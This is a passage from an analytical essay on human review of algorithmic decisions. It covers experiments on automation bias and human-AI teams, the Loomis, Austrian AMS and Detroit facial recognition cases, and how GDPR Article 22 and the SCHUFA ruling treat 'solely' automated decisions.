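The AI's error rate, *e* in the earlier notation, was 27% in both tasks. Reviewers who caught 40% of the AI's errors but spoiled 20% of its correct answers would produce about the result for hotel reviews. For birds, catching 80% and spoiling 6% would fit. The reported results don't include *d* and *f*, and other pairs would fit too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

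When an agency's algorithm predicts better than its staff, the staff are in the same position as the hotel reviewers, unless, like the Allegheny screeners, they have information the algorithm lacks.

The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (*g* = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Approving or refusing a claim belongs to the first kind, and drafting the letter that explains the decision belongs to the second.

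The comparison is slightly biased against combinations of people and AI. An agency has to choose between its staff and an AI in advance, but the analysis uses whichever scored better. Even if the two are equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the combination is compared with that higher score. The bias is largest when the two are close, so it probably doesn't explain much of the loss in cases like the hotel reviews.

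Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so combinations have not clearly become worse, but language models have not eliminated the loss. The agents may have misread some papers, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

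People can become more accurate with AI even if many of their remaining errors come from trusting it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. In an invented example, clinicians make 40 errors without the AI and 22 with it, 10 of them from following bad advice. Automation bias would again account for 45.5% of the errors made with AI, but patients would be much better off than without it.

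### Following advice that fits

Reviewers may also show selective adherence, which means following an algorithm mainly when it matches what they already believe. This differs from automation bias, because a reviewer can override the algorithm often and still let through the errors that fit a stereotype.

Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from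 an algorithm or an expert.

When the two researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear. They ran this test shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The experiments also do not show whether people trust algorithms too much in absolute terms, since participants could have trusted the algorithm and the expert too much by the same amount.

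A study of 124 Dutch police officers by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) offers some evidence that officials are selective about when they trust an algorithm. Officers read about a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing, and chose which of two places to go to intercept the suspect. A mock AI recommended one of the two. For the robbery, it recommended either a spot near the highway, where officers expect robbers to flee, or one that went against their experience. Officers trusted the AI about 0.4 points more, on a seven-point scale, when it agreed with their professional judgment (p = 0.003).

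The link from trust to action was weaker. Each additional point of trust was associated with roughly 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a gap of 0.4 points would raise the odds by only about 10%. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so Selten and colleagues could not tell whether officers were right to distrust advice that contradicted their years of experience.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

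The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, ran a much larger test of whether reviewers stop discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment had three steps:

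1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public did a sum-solving task and played a game in which they could return some of the money they had been lent. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both facts out.
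3. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or no model. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals did not rely on the AI much. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

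The advice still changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally, and warned that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both descriptions fit the data, but assessing the warning requires a comparison with the generic model deciding alone. Since the professionals followed that model so loosely, their choices were probably less biased than its own would have been. However, they reduced the influence of fair advice as much as that of discriminatory advice, and most would have earned more by following either model.

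The pay scheme limits what the result shows about oversight. It rewarded participants for picking good performers but not for treating applicants equally, so a professional who ignored the generic model on principle could expect to earn less. A reviewer whose main job was to prevent discrimination might have behaved differently. But real employers create a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

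Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. But their own analysis suggests less selective adherence than this implies, because professionals' preferences affected their choices by the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Someone who preferred men would often agree with an AI that favored men, but would have chosen many of the same men without it.

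An experiment at the University of Washington found far more deference. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, of whom four were equally qualified. The candidates' names and affiliations signalled race, and a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The title of Norton (2026) gives the main result: *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

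The candidates' equal qualifications probably explain much of the gap between this result and the 55% in the European study. If two candidates are equally good, the employer loses nothing by accepting the AI's choice, and no single file contains a reason to object. The bias is visible only in a tally of many decisions. To catch this kind of error, an agency has to show reviewers the tally or give the job to someone who can see it.

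### Explanations

The most popular remedy is to have the system explain its output. In the police experiment, half the recommendations included a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by highway, but the reasons did not significantly affect officers' trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing software on retired police officers and lay people. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no version helped people trust the system only when trust was warranted.

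In the Joint Research Centre's study, the screen explained every grade to the professionals by listing each characteristic with the plus or minus signs it had received. Those using the generic model could see that it gave men more credit than women, but they still followed it.

Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. But in their 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when a generative AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). That comparison is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. It also measures the gain over people working alone, which explanations could increase simply by persuading people to accept advice that is usually right.

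*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that may explain the mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check. An explanation that points to the income line on a payslip meets the first condition. A list of weights for age, income and education doesn't, because a reviewer would have to judge the whole case again to tell whether they led to the right answer.

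### Warnings and training

Warning reviewers that a system is weak seems more direct than explaining each output. The EU's AI Act relies partly on this idea when it expects reviewers to stay alert to automation bias. The European professionals received such a warning but were no more cautious with the generic model than with the fair one. However, the warning was about the whole system and did not help them decide which of the 12 pairs to worry about.

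A useful warning would identify the cases where the system often fails, such as two bird species it confuses or self-employed claimants it misjudges. Some participants in the bird and hotel experiment saw how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them. The combined figures don't show how much of the improvement on birds came from that information, and it wasn't enough to prevent poor results on hotel reviews.

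*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reported that training has a mixed record. HRD reports that bias in the Washington experiment dropped 13% when participants took a test of their unconscious associations before they began. The European professionals instead wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and they complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot tell whether their training worked.

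### Deciding first and asking a second person

An agency can also make reviewers record their own decision before showing them the algorithm's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar ways of making people think before accepting advice, and reported in 2021 that these can reduce over-reliance. But reviewers who have already recorded a decision may keep it even when the algorithm is right.

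Suppose an algorithm is right in 80% of cases, a reviewer working alone is right in 70%, each case has two possible answers, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases:

- both are right in 560 cases and both are wrong in 60;
- only the algorithm is right in 240;
- only the reviewer is right in 140.

If the reviewer always keeps the original answer, accuracy falls to 70% and the algorithm has no effect on the decisions. But the agency can still use the 380 disagreements by sending them to a second reviewer. When the reviewer and the algorithm agree, they are right 90% of the time, so most of the errors are among the cases where they disagree.

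The second reviewer has to settle at least 63% of the disputes correctly (240 out of 380) just to match the algorithm alone. A reviewer who settles 70% correctly would raise overall accuracy to 82.6%, a modest gain for reviewing every case once and 38% of them twice. The gain disappears if disputed cases are harder than average, or if the second reviewer defers to the algorithm's answer. Hiding the source of each answer would help reduce that deference, but in Allegheny County, where supervisors sign off on certain overrides, they know what the tool recommended.

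### Planted errors

A reviewer who has watched a system succeed for months may stop checking its output. Spatola reports that in his experiments, people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. His article gives no figures, but the finding fits Bainbridge's account of operators who watch a display where little happens.

Planted errors address this by giving reviewers something to find. Airports, for example, insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planted errors also let the agency tell reviewers at once what they missed, which is feedback the European professionals lacked.

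Planted errors are of limited use for judging individual officials, because each official sees too few of them. If a benefits official reviews 1,000 cases a year and 2% contain planted errors, the official sees 20. Someone who catches 10 of these could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Ten officials together would see 200, which is enough to show whether a team is paying attention or whether a new interface has helped. Planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, because officials who learn to spot a birth date in the wrong century may be no better at spotting a misread employment history.

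### Giving people a different part of the work

All these remedies still have a person check a complete answer produced by the AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check exams graded by a language model. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the model tended to misjudge. The researchers ran workshops and did not measure accuracy, so the preferred approaches may not catch more errors. Concentrating on borderline grades would miss any answer that the model had marked confidently but wrongly.

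Another option is to have the AI do the parts of a task it is better at and people do the rest. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work this way in advance, and the results were positive but inconclusive. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone (p = 0.005) and whichever of people or AI did better alone (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these links may not be causal. In a benefits office, the software might add up the payments while an official telephones the claimant to ask about a gap in the records. The official would then supply a fact, which is easier than guessing whether a prediction is wrong.

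### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory results could make review look either worse or better than it is in practice. They probably understate how well reviewers do when they have information of their own. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its models only facts that the professionals could also see. This keeps the comparison clean, but it also creates Bainbridge's "impossible task". Using lay participants may also make the results too pessimistic. In the 2026 analysis, people from online task markets gained less from AI than other participants did.

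Laboratories also remove some pressures that make review fail. Participants rarely have a backlog, a productivity target or a supervisor who dislikes overrides. They see errors far more often than most officials would, which helps keep them alert, and an hour-long experiment can't show what happens to their skills over several years. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure increased over-reliance, while having to answer to others for one's decisions reduced automation bias, and an office may have more of both conditions than a laboratory.

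An experiment can show that reviewers have a weakness, such as accepting biased advice without noticing the pattern, but the effect may be larger or smaller in an agency. The agency could measure it by giving its own staff closed cases with the complete files, and choosing at random which cases include the algorithm's advice and which advice contains an error. It would need cases where the right answer eventually became clear. For benefit claims, a later audit or a successful appeal might provide that answer, but the test would miss people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

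## Loomis, Austria's job-seeker score and a Detroit arrest: how a human reviewer is used to defend a system

Counting the errors that reviewers catch cannot show whether human review lends a system legitimacy. A reviewer's presence could make the public more willing to accept a system, persuade a court to permit it, or shift the blame for a mistake onto the person who used it. Each effect needs its own evidence because one can occur without the others. For example, a court may permit a system that the public detests, and a police chief may blame a detective for a mistake made with a system that nobody trusted much.

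### A sentence in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders. COMPAS rates three kinds of risk from 1 to 10, and Loomis scored high on all three.

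The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still mentioned "the risk assessment tools" when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis's two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS had denied him due process because he could not challenge the scores' accuracy while Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could see the scores, check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them, and argue that other facts proved the scores wrong. He also objected that COMPAS took account of gender. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, and that he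 had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

Loomis's remaining argument was that COMPAS describes groups, while Wisconsin promises each defendant an individual sentence. The justices relied most on human oversight in answering this argument. They agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person, and that a sentence decided by the score would raise constitutional problems. But the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the justices expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

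They attached conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and the judge has to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the method secret;
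- the scores rest on data about groups;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet completed a study of its accuracy on people in Wisconsin;
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The fourth warning is the most troubling because Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and still hadn't finished checking whether it worked there four years later. The justices relied on judges' discretion instead of that check, although a judge who sees one defendant at a time cannot discover that a score is too high for a whole class of people. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to explain on the record how they had considered the score. That would make a sentence easier to appeal, but judges still would not know how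 accurate the score was.

### Is the reasoning circular?

Green says that the justices contradicted themselves. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in showing it to judges if it may inform only the sentences they would have imposed anyway.

This fits what the justices said about Loomis better than it fits the rule they set. Other factors can independently support a sentence without making it the only possible one. Suppose a defendant's crime and record would justify anything from probation with drug treatment to two years in prison. A judge who chose probation partly because of a low score could still point to independent support for it. The justices listed diverting low-risk offenders from prison as a proper use of COMPAS. That use is hard to reconcile with their ban on using scores to decide whether someone goes to prison, unless they meant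 the ban to protect defendants only from high scores, which they did not say.

In Loomis's own case, the justices relied on something much weaker, the trial judge's own account. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk without realising it. The justices accepted the judge's account as proof that the score had not swayed him, but a judge who had been swayed without noticing would have said the same thing.

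Loomis is good evidence that human oversight can secure legal permission, because the justices made a judge's discretion a condition of using the scores. Research on judges' overrides is mixed on whether that discretion protects defendants. The vendor, equivant, headlined its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though the justices had said that they were in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the research on such tools.

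### Austria's "second opinion"

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a score in 2016 to estimate how likely each job seeker was to find work. The score used ten pieces of information, including age group, gender, nationality group, education, health limitations, care duties and the local job market. The software then sorted job seekers into groups with high, medium or low prospects. The score left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing, which an adviser could learn about by talking to the job seeker. The AMS planned to make the score compulsory for advisers from January 2021.

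The AMS defended the system by praising the score's objectivity and precision and by calling it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review, as Green reports from research by Doris Allhutter and colleagues. It likewise told the German weekly Jungle World that the score was right 85% of the time, which it called the best rate of any such algorithm in the EU, and its spokeswoman said that advisers made the final decision.

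These claims are compatible but in tension. The AMS would gain consistency only if advisers usually followed the score, while job seekers would gain protection only if advisers overrode it when it was wrong. At 85% accuracy, the score misplaces 150 of every 1,000 people. If Austrian advisers had overridden it as rarely as Polish clerks did, in about 1% of cases, they could have corrected at most 10 of those 150 errors. The AMS also cited its staff as a safeguard for the data used to calculate the score. In answers published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, it said that their duty of care made the data largely correct, but admitted that some entries would be wrong with over a million registered clients a year.

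Allhutter and Mager (2021) recount in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* that civil rights groups protested. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system. The ban would take effect on the planned launch date unless the AMS found a proper legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but doubted that this was worth much, because nobody outside the AMS could enforce the guidelines and some advisers might rely on the score alone.

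The courts then spent five years on what the adviser's role amounted to:

| Date | Who ruled | What they made of the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban, because guidelines and training left the final decision to advisers |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Overturned that judgment, because a final say on paper does not show who really decides |
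| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Found the system lawful, because advisers had real authority to decide |

The first judgment comes closest to what Green fears. The authority had argued that advisers, whose consultations had become shorter, would routinely adopt the score. The judges replied that how staff used the system was a separate question from whether it was lawful, and they accepted the written instructions as sufficient.

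The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the supreme administrative court, did not accept this. A few weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Austrian judges reasoned that training might show that advisers did not rely only on the score, but that it could still be decisive in practice. They sent the case back because nobody had established what else advisers would consider and how much it would count.

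The second time, the lower court ruled that the system complied with the GDPR. It found that advisers kept full authority over decisions, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers had to discuss the result with job seekers and record any disagreement, and that each office had an ombudsman for complaints. These are better safeguards than merely stating that a human decides. But the score never went into regular use, so no one can know how often advisers would have changed it under a normal workload.

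The victory came too late for the AMS. It had already been obliged to delete the system's data, and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The adviser's role eventually secured legal permission but did not win over the critics or save the system. This counts against any simple version of the claim that a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable.

### Why a reviewer is an easy defence

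Antonio Aloisi, a legal scholar, plausibly argues that regulators favour human review because it is easy to verify (summarised in Guillaud, 2026, *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*). An auditor can confirm in a minute that an organisation has named a reviewer. Testing whether a system discriminates takes data, expertise and time, and the result may be unwelcome.

Companies can have legal reasons to claim a human role too. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) adapt the term "greenwashing" to describe vague talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system sound safe. They note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have reduced its legal risk by saying that a human was involved. Both Aloisi and Wilson and colleagues identify an incentive to make such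 claims, but neither measured how often organisations do so. The Austrian judgment of 2020 shows that such a claim can succeed in court, at least for a while.

### The wrong man in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home for stealing watches from a shop. He had not stolen them, but he spent about 30 hours in custody. The case against him began when facial recognition software compared a blurry image from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and returned the one from his old driving licence. A detective put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She picked Williams, although she had seen only the video and not the theft itself.

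Officially, two people had checked the software's result, but the second check added very little. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing six faces with the same video was likely to choose him too. A useful check would have used other evidence, such as where Williams had been that day.

Green reports that representatives of all three companies that had supplied the system afterwards blamed the investigators. Detroit's police chief did too, telling the television programme *60 Minutes* that facial recognition had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

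They had a point. The document that reported the match said the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The detective ignored that warning, though he had the time and authority to look for better evidence. But the chief and the vendors had chosen to give detectives this software in a largely Black city, despite local opposition, when researchers had already found that such systems were less accurate on Black faces.

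The chief estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. He hadn't measured this, but the estimate shows how heavily he relied on detectives to catch errors. At that rate, 100 searches would produce 96 wrong matches and 4 right ones. Even if detectives rejected 95% of the wrong matches and kept all the right ones, they would be left with about five innocent people and four guilty ones. A department that relies on such software needs detectives to gather independent evidence every time, and it has to expect that some detectives will fail to do so.

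Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000. It agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Police now need independent evidence linking a matched person to the crime before they put that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's racial disparities and to audit its use in earlier arrests. These terms imply that the department's procedures were at fault. One careless investigation does not adequately explain the wrongful arrests, because by then Detroit police had wrongly arrested at least two other people after facial recognition searches.

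### London's officers

Police in London tested a different use of facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, in which cameras scanned crowds and alerted officers when a face seemed to match someone on a watchlist. An officer judged each alert before anyone approached the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the trials and counted 42 alerts they could analyse. Officers believed 26 of them (62%), but checks confirmed only 8 (19%). Green cites this as a case of officers trusting a system far more than they should have.

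The officers did exercise judgment, however, and dismissed 16 alerts. Four of the people they wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd, and 14 of the 22 they did stop were the wrong person. If all 16 dismissals were right, the officers caught a little over half of the known errors and spared some people an unnecessary stop.

The Metropolitan Police preferred to measure errors against everyone who walked past the cameras, which gave a rate of about 1 in 1,000. This rate and the researchers' can both be correct. The police figure is the chance that the system wrongly flags a passer-by, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the researchers' figure. An officer who had heard only the police figure could reasonably trust an alert that was probably wrong.

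### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in her account the moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

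Aloisi gives a more ordinary example, from when he was on standby for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. The gate staff were there to sort out the problem, but they could only give the two free seats to the first two people on the list. They would also have had to deal with any complaints from passengers.

The Detroit detective fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well, because he could have prevented the arrest. Blaming him was fair, but it drew attention away from his superiors, who had more power over how the department used the software. The term applies only when an operator's blame is out of proportion to their control. Judging that requires finding out what the operator could see, how much time they had and what would have happened to them if they had objected.

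In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants assigned blame for imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less. This suggests that a reviewer protects a system's makers mainly when the reviewer has also made a mistake. A reviewer who lets an error through has usually made one, so this could cover most cases in which review fails. But participants were judging imagined drivers, and people may judge officials differently.

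In Detroit, the chief's version prevailed in the television interview and the disciplinary process, but a lawsuit returned responsibility to the city four years later. Williams had civil rights lawyers and national press coverage, which people who lose a benefit payment through a similar mistake rarely have.

### Does a reviewer change what the public thinks?

Survey experiments can isolate a human reviewer's effect on public acceptance by describing the same system to different people with and without one. In a 2022 experiment, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin gave respondents short descriptions of public decisions and varied the type of decision, the data, the errors and the controls. Including a human reviewer made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. The effect was greatest for important decisions, such as those about parole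 and policing.

This is the most direct support for Green's view of the public, though respondents may have been sensible. Someone who hears that a system makes many mistakes and that a person checks its results might assume that the person catches the mistakes. If so, the reviewer makes the system more acceptable because people expect the review to work.

Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) found weaker effects when they asked people in Britain about AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to make the systems more acceptable, but it had less influence on whether people thought them fair. For parking permits, people preferred officials to have only limited input. Accuracy and the chance to appeal improved both acceptance and perceived fairness. There was little sign that human involvement made up for a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy or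 high cost, which suggests that reviewers don't work as a general-purpose reassurance.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) surveyed people about political decisions in the European Union. Respondents tended to see decisions by an algorithm alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and its results about the same whether elected politicians decided with an algorithm or without one, as they do now, but they considered the current arrangement more democratic.

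None of these experiments shows whether the effect persists when people learn that the review is cursory. A simple experiment with four groups would answer that. One group would read about a benefits algorithm with no reviewer, and the second about the same algorithm with a reviewer. The third would also learn that the reviewer spends 15 seconds on each case and changes 1% of the results, while the fourth would instead learn that the reviewer catches most of the planted errors in regular tests. If the third group trusted the system as much as the second, the mere presence of a reviewer would explain the effect. If its trust fell to the level of the first group, publishing figures on the quality of review would do much to prevent false reassurance.

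### How better review could lead to more harm

The legitimacy that human review lends a system would matter even if reviewers did their job fairly well. Suppose an agency uses an algorithm on 10,000 cases a year and wrongly harms 500 people. Adding human review would cut that to 400 for the same caseload. But the reviewers reassure the legislature, which lets the agency extend the system to 15,000 cases. The system now harms 600 people a year, 20% more than before review was added, although each case is less likely to result in harm.

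In general, let *c* be the share of harm per case that review removes, *n₀* the number of cases the agency would handle with the algorithm if there were no review, and *n₁* the number it handles with review. Total harm rises when

*n₁(1 − c) > n₀*

The better the review, the more the system has to grow before the extra cases cancel out the benefit:

| Harm per case that review removes | Growth in cases that cancels the benefit |
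|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Weak review is therefore the most dangerous kind in this respect, because a small expansion is enough to outweigh it.

Only growth caused by review counts against it. If the agency in the example would have expanded to 13,000 cases anyway, review reduces the number of people harmed from 650 to 600. The calculation also leaves out what would otherwise have happened to the extra 5,000 people. If caseworkers used to decide those cases and made more mistakes than the algorithm and reviewer do together, the expansion is an improvement. A system may also do enough good in each case to justify some harm.

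Nobody has shown that oversight mandates lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have refused. Green infers this from how officials and courts argue, but an agency may cite its reviewers to defend a system it would have bought anyway. Loomis comes closest to showing it, since the justices might have kept COMPAS out of sentencing if judges had had no discretion over it. But Wisconsin's corrections department was already using the tool for other purposes. In Austria, having advisers review the score did not bring it into regular use. The Detroit case shows who was blamed after an arrest, but not why the city had acquired the software.

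It is also unclear what legislators and agencies would do without a mandate for human review. Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them. That condition helped spread the technology if legislators would otherwise have banned it, but it restrained agencies if legislators would otherwise have passed no law, since agencies could then have used the technology without review. Researchers could study places that introduced mandates at different times and compare how many systems agencies bought before and after. They could also ask officials to choose between proposed systems, some with a review requirement and some without.

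Such a study might find that mandates discourage adoption. An agency that would save £3 a case with an algorithm has no financial reason to buy one if the law makes the agency spend £5 a case on a reviewer. But the agency could restore the saving by giving reviewers less time per case, so a mandate that sets no standard for the review does little to deter a cheap and careless system.

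## GDPR Article 22 and the rule against "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the best-known oversight mandate, sets no explicit standard for human review either. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A loan refusal would normally qualify, but a film recommendation would not. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

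GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to the rule. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Paragraph 3, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, requires an organisation relying on a contract or consent to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

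Human intervention after the decision helps only the people who ask for it. If a fifth of the people wrongly treated ask, and the reviewer corrects 80% of their cases, 84% of the errors remain. A reviewer who looked at every case in advance and caught only 40% of the errors would leave 60%. But a person who complains can supply facts missing from the record, which makes a high correction rate more plausible, and the reviewer can't overturn correct decisions that nobody disputes.

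### The forerunner of 1995

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained a similar rule. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated someone's personal characteristics, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In 1992, while the directive was still a proposal, the European Commission explained its concern that software gives its results "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

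That describes automation bias well, but the rule that followed applied only when no person took part in the decision, so it did not cover cases where a person defers to the machine.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept the word "solely". It added the consent exception and the right to human intervention, and it let regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

### The loophole and the "token gesture"

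If an employee's click on "confirm" were enough to take a loan refusal outside Article 22, the bank would need none of the three exceptions and the applicant would lose the right to human intervention. An applicant could therefore be worse off with a nominal reviewer than with none. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, tried to rule out this kind of quasi-automation in guidelines completed in February 2018.

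The guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Zwenne (2022), in slides for a law course at Leiden, quotes the guidelines' example of a decision outside the rule, in which software produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

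The "other factors" matter most here because they give the reviewer independent grounds for disagreeing. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and outsiders can rarely see what a reviewer took into account.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed the loophole in a different way in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld how it weighted the data as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

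The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with an insufficient score. The judges were also concerned that treating only the lender's action as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never objects.

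An overall override rate would be a poor way to apply this test. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with low scores, and refuses 95 of those. It also refuses 180 of the 900 applicants with good scores because their income is too low. The lender has departed from the score in 185 cases, or 18.5%, about as often as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, yet only 5% of applicants with low scores get a loan. An investigator would need the override rate for that group.

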